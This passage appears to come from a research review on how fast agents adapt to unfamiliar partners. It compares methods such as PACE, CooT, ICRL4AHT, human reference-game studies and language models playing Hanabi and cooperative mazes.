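In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested their method, PACE, in a kitchen much like this example. Biswas and colleagues later compared PACE, among other methods, with NestRL. In the PACE kitchen, a counter separates the two cooks, so they have to pass ingredients and dishes across it. A wall divides the kitchen into an upper and a lower room, and each cook sees only the room it is in. The partner prefers one of nine recipes and ignores anything that isn't part of it. The agent can find out which recipe by walking into the lower room and looking, but looking earns no reward.

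An agent can score higher on the training objective by gathering information about its partner, but it may never discover this by trial and error. The information doesn't help until the agent has learned to act on it, and the agent can't learn to act on information it never collects. PACE therefore gives the agent an extra reward for gathering information about its partner.

PACE first condenses the record into a short list of numbers, z:

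$$e_n = \frac{1}{T_n}\sum_{t} f(o_{n,t},\,a_{n,t}), \qquad z = g\left(\frac{e_1 + \dots + e_N}{N}\right)$$

Here f and g are small neural networks, o is what the agent saw, a is what it did, e_n is the resulting average for episode n, and N is the number of episodes in the record so far. Another network, the identifier, predicts from z which training partner the agent is playing with. The bonus is the probability the identifier assigns to the correct partner. Ma and colleagues trained PACE with 18 partners. If two of them wanted each recipe, the bonus would start at about 1/18 and rise to about 1/2 once the agent had seen which recipe its partner wanted. The bonus shrinks to zero during training, and the agent doesn't need it with a new partner.

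PACE succeeded 55 per cent of the time over five episodes with each of nine new partners. Five other methods succeeded between 5 and 11 per cent of the time, no better than always making the same dish. An agent designed for each partner succeeded every time. Without the bonus, PACE's success rate fell to 17 per cent because the agent stopped visiting the lower room, which the full version visited about once in five episodes.

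However, the new partners were similar to the training partners. They chose from the same nine recipes and differed only in how they picked between equally short routes and how often they acted at random. PACE had to identify which of nine familiar preferences its partner had, so the experiment tested recognition more than adaptation to new behaviour.

When Ma and colleagues replaced the partner after five episodes without telling the agent, its success rate over ten episodes was 44 per cent. The agent used a separate rule, based on its rewards, to detect the change and clear its record.

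*CooT* reports much worse results for PACE. It tested PACE in five Overcooked kitchens by adding the identifier and the bonus to HSP-meta, the agent that condenses recent episodes into a list of numbers. PACE had the lowest overall score of any method in the main comparison. The paper suggests that training the policy, the encoder and the identifier together made learning unstable. The kitchens may also have suited PACE badly. Both cooks could see everything, so with no hidden room to look into, an exploration bonus had less to add.

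### CooT: copying agents that already know their partner

*CooT*, short for Coordination Transformer, has no identifier and no exploration bonus. Its main network, a transformer like those used in language models, takes the raw record of recent episodes as its input. It learns by imitation, in three steps:

1. The researchers start with 36 pairs of trained agents for each kitchen. Each pair consists of a partner with its own habits and a best response trained to play with it. They took 21 of the pairs from a hidden-utility (HSP) population and 15 from a maximum-entropy (MEP) population.
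2. They record 200 to 250 episodes of each pair playing together, about 8,250 in all.
3. They show the network five episodes from one pair, followed by a separate situation, and train it to predict what that pair's best response would do there.

The loss for each example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(\hat a \mid s, C)$$

where C is the five-episode context, s is the new situation and â is the best response's action. If the network gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives it 0.1, the loss is 2.3. With 125 contexts per pair and 70 situations per context, each kitchen supplies 36 × 125 × 70 = 315,000 examples.

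The correct action in a given situation can depend on the partner, so the network has to use the context. For example, a cook standing between the plates and the onions should fetch a plate if its partner avoids plates, and an onion if its partner always brings the plates. The researchers also draw the situations separately from the contexts, so the network can't succeed by continuing the recording.

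With each new partner, CooT starts with an empty context. It adds each episode to the context once the episode ends, and keeps only the latest five. Unlike PACE, CooT never learns to test its partner, because the agents it copies are already adapted to their own partners and gain nothing by experimenting. It therefore depends on whatever evidence the partner happens to provide.

### How well CooT cooperates

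The researchers tested CooT with 10 to 15 unfamiliar partners in each kitchen, for 50 episodes per partner. They measured success by best-response proximity, which is the agent's score divided by the score of a best response trained for that partner. If the best response earns 100 points, an agent that earns 57 has a proximity of 0.57.

The table compares CooT with HSP, the strongest of the other methods, and with an imitation network that learned from the same recordings but chooses its actions based only on the current situation.

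| Kitchen | CooT | HSP | Imitation without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Coordination Ring with several recipes | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Bothway Coordination | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Overall | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

CooT's overall lead over HSP exaggerates the benefit of adaptation. CooT averaged 12.6 points more than HSP, and about three quarters of that lead came from one kitchen, Bothway Coordination. The imitation network, which has no memory and can't adapt, did almost as well as CooT there, so copying good teammates was apparently enough in that kitchen.

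The kitchen with several recipes gives better evidence of adaptation. The imitation network reached 0.10 there, and a version with memory of the current episode reached 0.25. CooT, which also remembers earlier episodes, reached 0.50. The networks also differ in design, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless CooT makes some use of its record of earlier episodes.

An overall proximity of 0.57 is far from full adaptation. In Coordination Ring, the partners' own best responses delivered a little over four soups per episode on average, while CooT delivered fewer than two and had no advantage over HSP. With two other sets of test partners, *CooT* reports 46.0 points for CooT and 46.5 for HSP on the first set, and 47.3 and 36.1 on the second. CooT's scores on the second set varied too much between training runs to establish a lead.

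The researchers also tried CooT in a simulated football game, where it joined two unfamiliar attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. It averaged 2.5 goals per episode, compared with 2.0 for imitation without memory and 1.5 for HSP.

### How quickly CooT improves

The finding that CooT improves within 15 episodes is an average over five kitchens, and the speed varied a lot between them. The paper gives average scores for the first episode, the first five and the first ten in two kitchens, from which one can calculate the following:

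| Kitchen | Episode 1 | Episodes 2–5 | Episodes 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 29.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Counter Circuit | 21.3 | 21.0 | 24.4 |

In Coordination Ring, CooT gained about 12 points within its first few episodes and almost nothing afterwards. HSP averaged 41.1 there without adapting, so CooT's improvement only made up for a weaker start. HSP would probably be the better choice for a short partnership there, judged by the regret measure from the Hanabi benchmark.

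In Counter Circuit, CooT hardly improved in the first ten episodes. It averaged 28.3 over 50 episodes, so if the two tests are comparable, most of its improvement must have come after the tenth episode. In the kitchen with several recipes, it kept improving for all 50 episodes.

CooT may score higher after the first episode simply because the network plays better with a full context than with an empty one, and not because it has learned about this particular partner. An experiment in Coordination Ring helps to rule this out. The researchers let CooT play several episodes with one partner, replaced that partner with a very different one, and counted the episodes until CooT reached its usual score with the new partner. This took one to six episodes, 3.7 on average. CooT's context was full throughout, so the temporary drop in score after the switch suggests that it was still acting on what it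 had seen of the old partner.

Recovery within six episodes is weak evidence that CooT can detect a change of partner. CooT keeps only the last five episodes, so by the sixth episode after a switch its record contains nothing about the old partner. That alone would produce recovery at about that point. In three of the six switches, CooT recovered in one or two episodes, while most of its record still came from the old partner, which is better evidence that it can detect a change.

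CooT scored 33.9 in Coordination Ring with one episode of context, 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. The researchers suggest that older episodes become misleading as CooT changes its own play. This may be so, but the differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs.

The order of events within the record also seems to matter. Shuffling individual steps during training lowered the score from 37.5 to 29.4, but shuffling blocks of 20 steps did not lower it. This may be a weakness of PACE's encoder, because averaging over all steps discards their order.

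### CooT with people

In *CooT*'s human study, 36 participants each played eight episodes in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. The order of the agents was random, and participants didn't know which agent was which.

| Agent | Average score | Rating for adaptivity | Participants who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation without memory | 51.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
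| HSP | 40.5 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT clearly led in the scores and in the participants' choice of best agent, but participants rated it only slightly more adaptive than MEP. Nine people described CooT as adapting to them, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. One participant wrote that it blocked the way at first but got better over time, while another complained that it played well but did not adapt.

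People also adjust to their partners, and the paper reports only the average score over each set of eight episodes, so we can't tell how much of the adapting CooT did. An agent whose behaviour is easy to predict could score well because people learn to work around it.

Scores with simulated partners predicted these results poorly. In the same kitchen, HSP scored slightly higher than CooT with simulated partners but came last with people.

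### Fast adaptation needs long preparation

CooT needs few episodes with each new partner because it has already learned from many others. Training it for one kitchen took about 19 hours on a single graphics processor, including recording the 8,250 episodes. This doesn't include training the 36 partners and their best responses. The researchers mostly avoided that step by downloading agents that others had trained.

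CooT depends on this preparation. With 12 training pairs instead of 36, its score in Coordination Ring fell from 38.3 to 29.1. With 150 recorded episodes per pair instead of 250, it fell to 27.4.

Jing and colleagues give enough detail to estimate how many episodes it takes to produce such data. For each kitchen, they trained a new learner with each of 80 partners, for 60 million steps each. At 400 steps per episode, that is 150,000 episodes per partner and 12 million per kitchen, not counting the episodes needed to train the partners. If fine-tuning took 100,000 episodes per new partner, an agent that adapted immediately would have to meet 120 partners before this preparation saved any episodes overall.

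As with PLASTIC, though, the agent can gather this experience before it meets anyone.

### A benchmark where in-context agents barely adapted

Jing and colleagues' benchmark, ICRL4AHT, uses kitchens from OvercookedV2, where each cook sees only the five-by-five square around it. The required recipe changes after each correct delivery. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

They tested three methods, all trained on recordings of learners that improved while playing with a fixed partner:

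- **Algorithm Distillation (AD)** predicts the learner's next action from the record so far. Because the recordings run from beginner to expert, the network should learn to continue the improvement when it reads a record of its own play.
- **Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT)** predicts what the fully trained learner would do in a given situation. CooT is an adaptation of this method.
- **AMAGO-Offline** is a meta-reinforcement learning method. It learns from the same recordings but tries to maximise reward instead of copying actions.

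The partners in the recordings were all trained with reinforcement learning, while the test partners were hand-written programs of four types, with five versions of each. One type follows the current recipe but depends heavily on its teammate, and another stays mostly in its own part of the kitchen. An assembly-line type specialises in certain tasks, and a greedy type does whatever seems most valuable at the moment. Each agent played 100 episodes with each partner.

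| Test | AD | DPT | AMAGO-Offline | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners in familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners in new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The individual scores in Jing and colleagues' results confirm the averages above. Their discussion gives different averages for familiar kitchens, 12.4 for DPT and 5.5 for random play, but those figures belong to other columns of the results.

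The agents' scores hardly changed from one episode to the next. Jing and colleagues also compared each agent's last 20 episodes with its first 20 and found only small gains. These comparisons are needed because an agent with poor scores overall could still have adapted, if it started badly and then improved.

That comparison could miss fast adaptation. If an agent rose steadily from 20 to 40 points over its first five episodes and then stayed at 40, its first 20 episodes would average 37.5, and the measured gain would be only 2.5 points. The standard context is 500 steps, or five episodes, so most of the improvement would probably come that early. However, the episode-by-episode curves were also flat in nearly all cases, so the comparison probably didn't hide a large effect.

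A longer context helped little. In the kitchen called test wide, where random play scored 0, DPT's score rose from −15.9 with 500 steps to −8.7 with 2,000, while AD's fell from −7.9 to −8.8. Extending the context to 10,000 steps brought only modest further improvement.

Jing and colleagues also enlarged the networks from 4 layers to 12 and trained them for five times as many steps. The scores rose a little, but the curves stayed flat. Replacing AD's transformer with a recurrent network made almost no difference.

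### Some of the tests left little room for adaptation

The test has a problem that the averages don't show. This table lists DPT's score, then the score for random play, for each type of partner in the familiar kitchens.

| Kitchen | Recipe follower | Territorial | Assembly line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coord simple | 0 / −4.6 | 0 / −5.0 | 10.0 / 5.1 | 40.0 / 35.2 |
| Coord ring | 0 / −1.3 | 0 / −1.4 | 12.0 / 10.4 | 40.0 / 38.8 |
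| Test simple | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 9.7 | 40.0 / 40.0 |
| Demo simple | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 12.0 / 10.9 | 40.0 / 38.9 |
| Demo wide | 1.0 / 0 | 9.4 / 0 | 14.8 / 0 | 11.5 / 0.8 |
| Test wide | −23.4 / 0 | −11.1 / 0 | −19.8 / 0 | −9.3 / 0 |

In the first four kitchens, the partner determines the score. A greedy partner delivers about two dishes whatever its teammate does, so even a random teammate scores about 40. With the recipe followers and the territorial partners, every method scores about zero. AD's results in these kitchens are almost identical to DPT's.

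A flat curve at 40 may mean that the pair has reached the most it can deliver in the time available. A flat curve at zero is harder to interpret because Jing and colleagues compare the methods with random play but not with a best response trained for each test partner, so it is unclear whether any agent could have scored more. *CooT* avoids this problem by reporting the best response's score with every partner, and its proximity average excludes partners with whom even the best response scores zero.

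In the demo wide kitchen, DPT averaged 9.1 and random play 0.2, so DPT had learned something useful there, even though it didn't improve during the test. In the test wide kitchen, both AD and DPT did worse than random play, because a random agent rarely delivers anything and so avoids the penalty for wrong dishes. Test wide is the larger of the kitchens in which Gessler and colleagues found that no method averaged more than 23 points with strangers. It also lowers the overall averages considerably; without it, DPT would average 12.0 in familiar kitchens and random play 8.9.

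Trained agents could also hinder their partners. In one new kitchen, a vertical mirror image of a training kitchen, greedy partners scored 17.9 with a random teammate and 2.3 with DPT.

These problems weaken the claim that in-context methods are no better than random play, but they don't explain why the agents failed to get better in demo wide, where they had room to improve.

### Why the results conflict

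The amount of training can't explain why CooT adapted and the agents in ICRL4AHT didn't. CooT's transformer has four layers and is half as wide as the smallest one Jing and colleagues tested. It learned from 36 partners and about 1.7 million recorded steps per kitchen, compared with 80 partners and 150 million steps in ICRL4AHT.

An obvious difference between CooT and ICRL4AHT is their test partners. CooT found that its training and test partners needed different teammates, because best responses trained for one group scored poorly with the other. But all the test partners and 21 of the 36 training partners had learned from hidden rewards for events such as picking up onions. In ICRL4AHT, the hand-written test partners chose a different action from the training partners in more than half of the situations sampled.

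This is only part of the explanation. Jing and colleagues also tested AD and DPT with new partners trained by reinforcement learning, which were more similar to the partners in the recordings. The agents scored somewhat better but still adapted very little.

The agent's limited view in ICRL4AHT probably matters more. The partner is often out of sight, so the agent has to infer its behavior from partial observations. In CooT's kitchens, the agent always sees its partner, so five episodes give it five complete demonstrations of the partner's behavior.

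Jing and colleagues tested this by adding the partner's actions to the record. In familiar kitchens, AD's average rose only from 8.1 to 9.0, and they conclude that missing information was not the main problem. But an action in the record shows only that the partner moved left, for example, or used whatever was in front of it. If the partner is out of sight, the record still doesn't reveal whether the partner picked up a plate or put an onion in a pot, so the experiment doesn't rule out the limited view as a cause.

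Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* that partners with different habits can look alike to an agent that sees only part of what they do. In their method, a network that sees what both agents see helps train a second network, which has only one agent's view, to tell such partners apart. The agent also learns to predict where its hidden partner is and what it will do next. With 12 unfamiliar partners in a ring-shaped layout, the agent scored 125.8, compared with 77.3 for the next best method. It also had a clear lead in two of the other three layouts. These scores measure how well an agent plays without prior experience of the partner, so they show that making inferences about a hidden partner helps, but not that an agent can improve over several episodes.

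AD may have failed because its standard context of five episodes shows too little of a learner's improvement. Each recording in ICRL4AHT covers 146 episodes of a learner's progress. If the learner's score rose steadily from 0 to 40, it would improve by only about 1.4 points in any five episodes, so AD could predict most actions well without learning how to improve. A context of 100 episodes would include a rise of about 27 points, yet AD barely benefited from longer contexts, so this is unlikely to be the whole problem.

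DPT's training target is nearly the same as CooT's, since both networks copy an agent that has already adapted to its partner, but they act on different information. CooT receives a short history of the current episode along with its record of earlier ones. In ICRL4AHT, DPT receives only its current view and the episodes it has finished. If the agent sees the required recipe and then moves away, the network has no record of that recipe when the agent reaches the ingredients. This missing information could account for many of DPT's wrong deliveries.

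AMAGO-Offline learns to maximise reward instead of copying actions, and it didn't adapt either, so the limited view and the unfamiliar partners explain the failure more convincingly than the training target does. Jing and colleagues didn't test CooT, and the CooT study used only fully visible kitchens, so neither study isolates the cause.

None of these studies tested in-context adaptation in Hanabi, so it is also uncertain which result is the better guide to that game. Yang and colleagues point out that a Hanabi player sees every move its partner makes, and that the rules fix what it can't see. In this respect Hanabi is closer to CooT's kitchens. But an Overcooked agent can often tell what its partner wants by watching where the partner goes, whereas a Hanabi agent has to work out what a hint means without seeing its own cards.

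## How quickly do people and language models adjust to a new partner?

The Hanabi learners look very slow compared with people. Two strangers can agree on short names for a dozen unfamiliar shapes in less than half an hour. But naming shapes is easier than Hanabi in several ways, and researchers who have paired people with artificial Hanabi players gave them only a few games with each artificial player. Language models bring broad knowledge to the game but no training with their partner, and their Hanabi scores mostly come from games with a partner they have just met.

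### Pairs of people need only a few rounds

Psychologists use repeated reference games, in which one person describes the same set of objects to another several times, to study how conventions form. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated two students on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 abstract figures. One student, the director, described the figures so that the other, the matcher, could put their own set in the same order. Each of the eight pairs did this six times, which took about 25 minutes.

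One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with the biggest drop between the first and second rounds. The matcher accepted the director's opening description without further discussion for 18 per cent of the figures in the first round, 55 per cent in the second and 75 per cent in the third.

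In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) repeated the task by text chat with 83 pairs. The share of matchers who sent at least one message, often a question, fell from 75 per cent in the first round to 4 per cent in the sixth. Different pairs settled on different names for the same figure, so the names were arbitrary conventions, useful only to people who shared them.

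General practice at describing shapes doesn't explain why descriptions get shorter. When people described the same figures repeatedly for an imagined future partner, their descriptions did not get shorter. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe a pair who needed 54 words for a figure in the first round, 11 in the third and 4 in the sixth. When a newcomer replaced the matcher after six rounds, directors returned to longer descriptions and then shortened them again.

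Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, measured this reset in 23 groups of four people. Each person played 16 trials with each of the other three in turn, naming each of four figures four times. The study's regression results imply that descriptions got about 17 per cent shorter with each round and about 54 per cent longer when the partner changed, so a new partner undid roughly three quarters of the shortening. But people's opening descriptions became about 18 per cent shorter with each successive partner, which suggests that they carried over some of what they had learned.

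### Working out what the partner means

To explain this pattern, Hawkins and colleagues propose that people keep separate beliefs about what words mean to a particular partner and what they mean to people in general. For partner k, the model updates both by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\phi_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \;\propto\; P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\;P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\;P(\Theta)$$

Here φ_k is the set of meanings that partner k attaches to words, Θ describes the meanings common in the community, and D_k is the record of what the partner has said and chosen. One unusual partner changes φ_k a lot and Θ only a little. If several partners use the same name, Θ changes too, and the speaker starts using that name with strangers.

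Two simpler models fit the results less well. In the first, simulated speakers used a single vocabulary for everyone. Their agreement with their current partner fell from 99 to 85 per cent after the first change of partner, because they kept using the old partner's names, but the human groups showed no such drop. In the second, simulated speakers kept a completely separate vocabulary for each partner and so started from scratch every time, whereas people's opening descriptions got shorter from one partner to the next.

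The model may also explain why people adjust so quickly. A simple reinforcement learner becomes more likely to repeat a word that worked and less likely to repeat one that failed. A person can instead infer what the word means to the partner and use that to decide what to say, so one observation affects many later choices. For example, if the partner calls one figure "martini", other names probably refer to other figures, since the partner would otherwise have used one of them for this figure.

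People also apply a new convention beyond the case where they formed it. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), pairs played 30 rounds with one set of ten figures. Before and after the game, each person described 20 other figures alone. The conventions carried over to figures the pair had never discussed. A Hanabi learner needs the same ability because positions almost never repeat.

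### Why naming shapes is easier than Hanabi

Six rounds of 12 figures require 72 successful descriptions, which is about the number of hints in three Hanabi games if each game contains about 25. This does not mean that three games should be enough for a Hanabi learner.

The players in a reference game can say anything, and a confused matcher can ask a question, whereas a Hanabi player has ten kinds of hint and can't ask what one meant. Both players in the chat experiment also learned after every trial whether the matcher had chosen correctly, while the consequences of a misunderstood discard in Hanabi may not show until many turns later.

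The director and the matcher also adjust to each other. The director chooses descriptions that the matcher seems to understand, and the matcher learns the names the director uses. In the Hanabi benchmark, only the learner adjusts.

The two tasks also measure different kinds of improvement. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students placed only 2 per cent of the figures wrongly over the whole experiment, so they mainly became more efficient at something they could already do. Matchers in the chat version chose correctly in about four-fifths of first-round trials. A Hanabi learner that scores 10 out of 25 with its new partner starts from a much worse position.

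People start with a shared language and a lifetime of practice at adjusting to other speakers. It is therefore fairer to compare a person's six rounds with the performance of an agent that has trained with many partners, such as the one in *CooT*, which improved within 15 episodes of Overcooked. The benchmark's Hanabi learners are a less fair comparison because they had never practised adapting. The experiments with people show that a well-prepared learner can form conventions quickly, but they give no reason to expect the same from an unprepared one.

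### People playing Hanabi with artificial partners

Hanabi itself would give a more direct comparison, but the published human studies are short. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played one game to get used to the interface, then three games with each of two agents. One agent was trained with other-play, and the other, SmartBot, followed hand-written rules. Scores did not differ significantly between the two agents, but people clearly preferred SmartBot and trusted it more.

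Scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first. Siu and colleagues suggest that people were adapting their play over time. Each person had a different partner in the second set, so the improvement between sets can't come from getting to know one partner and more likely came from practice with Hanabi or the interface. Scores also tended to rise from game to game within a set. This could reflect learning about the partner, but it could also come from general practice, and the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061).

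A more recent study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), gave people even less time with each partner. Its 94 participants played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. It was designed to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Two or three games are too few to tell whether a person would match a frozen agent's conventions after 10 games or 100.

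It is also hard to say what score a good human pair should reach. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs on hanab.live, while the 1,858 two-player games released by Dizdarević and colleagues average 23.37. None of the released games scores below 13, so the worst games seem to have been left out. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which also biases the records.

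People don't always like a partner they score well with. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested a wider range of agents with 241 people. They found that the team's score only weakly predicted which agents people preferred, and did so less well than the variety of an agent's actions, how often it made obviously good or bad moves, and how well it played with other kinds of agent.

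### A test with imitations of human players

Testing every new agent with people is slow and expensive, so for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built agents called human proxies to stand in for people. They first trained networks to imitate the moves in 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live. Those players follow the H-group conventions, a large collection of techniques that people learn and combine in different ways.

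Imitation alone produced fragile players. When two copies of an imitation network played together, they lost all three lives in 11 to 18 per cent of their games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human habits:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{IPPO}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{BC}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{HP}}\big)$$

L_IPPO is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the network scores better. D_KL measures how far the proxy's action probabilities, π_HP, have moved from those of the imitation network, π_BC, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The two finished proxies for two-player games lost all their lives in at most 0.1 per cent of games and scored 22.6 and 23.0 with copies of themselves. They still exactly predicted 63 per cent of human moves, 3 and 8 percentage points below the imitation networks.

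Entrants may train on the 1,858 released games but can't download the proxies. Each entrant plays with the proxies through a website, in a single run of 1,000 games. The table shows the first two-player results.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation network | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
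| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then self-play with the penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| IPPO | none | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation only | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |
| For reference: best response to an imitation network | full collection | 22.59 | 23 |

Off-belief learning came first even though it used no human games. This suggests that much of what the proxies do makes sense to a partner that starts from the literal meaning of hints. But its lead depends on the kind of unfamiliar partner. With the varied pool of artificial agents in the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, an off-belief agent averaged 13.5 and an other-play agent 16.4, the reverse of their order here. The two studies may have used different other-play agents, but the off-belief agent also scored much higher here, at 21.0.

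The agent in the second row learned from a limited record. Its designers trained a network to imitate the 1,858 games and used that network as a fixed practice partner, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked. The imitation network played very poorly, scoring 2.12 with the proxies, but it was accurate enough for the agent to learn a response that scored 19.41. Using the full collection, about 54 times as many games, added only 3.2 points.

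An agent could use the same approach with one new partner, by building a model of the partner from a few real games and then practising with the model for as long as necessary. The challenge doesn't test this. Its 1,858 games come from a whole community of players, and are far too many to ask of one person. The proxies are also imitations, and Dizdarević and colleagues left games between people and proxies to future work.

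### Language models as Hanabi players

A language model can read the rules, reason about a partner's motives and draw on what people have written about the game. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, with ten games for each team size. Each team consisted of copies of one model, and the researchers gave them information in three ways:

- Watson, the simplest set-up, supplies the visible cards, the tokens, the discards and what each player knows directly from hints.
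- Sherlock adds a list of the colours and ranks each card could still have, along with advice on strategy and instructions to calculate probabilities.
- Mycroft takes away the computed list. The model has to make its own deductions and write them down, and it gets these notes back on its next turn.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, generally scored above 13, and the other models scored below 10. The best models averaged roughly 15 to 18, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced people. Under Mycroft, where models had to keep their own notes, OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than under Sherlock, while o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower. Part of the difficulty was therefore keeping track of the cards rather than understanding a partner.

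In the cross-play test, one copy of xAI's Grok-3-mini joined a team of o4-mini players. Under Mycroft, all-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9 points, all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. Even in five-player games, where Grok-3-mini took a fifth of the turns, adding it raised the score by about 1.7 points. Agents trained by self-play do far worse with unfamiliar partners.

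The likely reason is that the two language models had never trained together at Hanabi, so they had no private code that a new partner would fail to understand. Both probably relied on plain hints and widely known strategies. But this was only one pair of models, and mediocre players' scores have less room to fall after a mismatch than near-perfect players' scores. All of these models also date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the scores don't show how well current models play.

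Dizdarević and colleagues tested one language model, DeepSeek-R1, with their human proxies. In two-player games it averaged 5.43, and 9.91 when its instructions described the H-group conventions. The median was zero both times, so at least half of its games ended with all three lives lost. These averages are not directly comparable with the 14.2 that DeepSeek-R1 scored with a copy of itself in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, because that paper let teams keep their points after losing all their lives and the challenge did not.

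DeepSeek-R1 did better in three-player games, where its averages of 14.38 and 14.62 were the highest among the agents tested. That comparison did not include off-belief learning because the researchers had no three-player version of it.

### When partners can talk but still misunderstand each other

Language models can also fail to agree on a convention when they are free to discuss it. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 models small mazes to solve. Each of two players saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. The score was

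$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and b is the distance still left at the end. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step path scores 0.75.

Most of the models could solve the mazes at least partly when one model had both half-maps. Nearly all did worse when working with a copy of themselves. In one failure, a player gave positions as row and then column, while its copy read them as column and then row. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch didn't show at first. Two copies of a model can therefore start with different conventions even though their weights are identical.

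The opening message made a large difference. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 spoke first, it tended to set out a coordinate system and ask for the missing information. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's less precise style. Davidson and colleagues also found that a single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without o3.

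Stating a convention at the start can save the partner from having to work it out, but Hanabi's rules don't allow this. Copying a partner's style is a quick way to adjust, but in the mazes it could make the team perform worse.

### Playing well at first is not the same as improving

A language model that plays well in its first game with a stranger may have learned nothing about that stranger. To measure adaptation, researchers would have to let it play several games with the same partner while keeping a record of the earlier ones, and check whether its score rises.

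These three studies of language models measure how well the models cooperate at a first meeting, not how much they improve over repeated games with the same partner. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* averages over separate games, and the notes in its Mycroft set-up track the current game. The instructions given to DeepSeek-R1 described only the current position, whether or not they included the conventions. Davidson and colleagues scored single conversations.

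The DeepSeek-R1 result suggests that recognising a partner's conventions may not be enough. The written description gave the model information that it would otherwise have had to infer over many games. Its average rose by 4.5 points, which is probably a real improvement, since the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 with a standard deviation of 10 points and 100 games for each version. But the model still lost all its lives in at least half of its games with the description.
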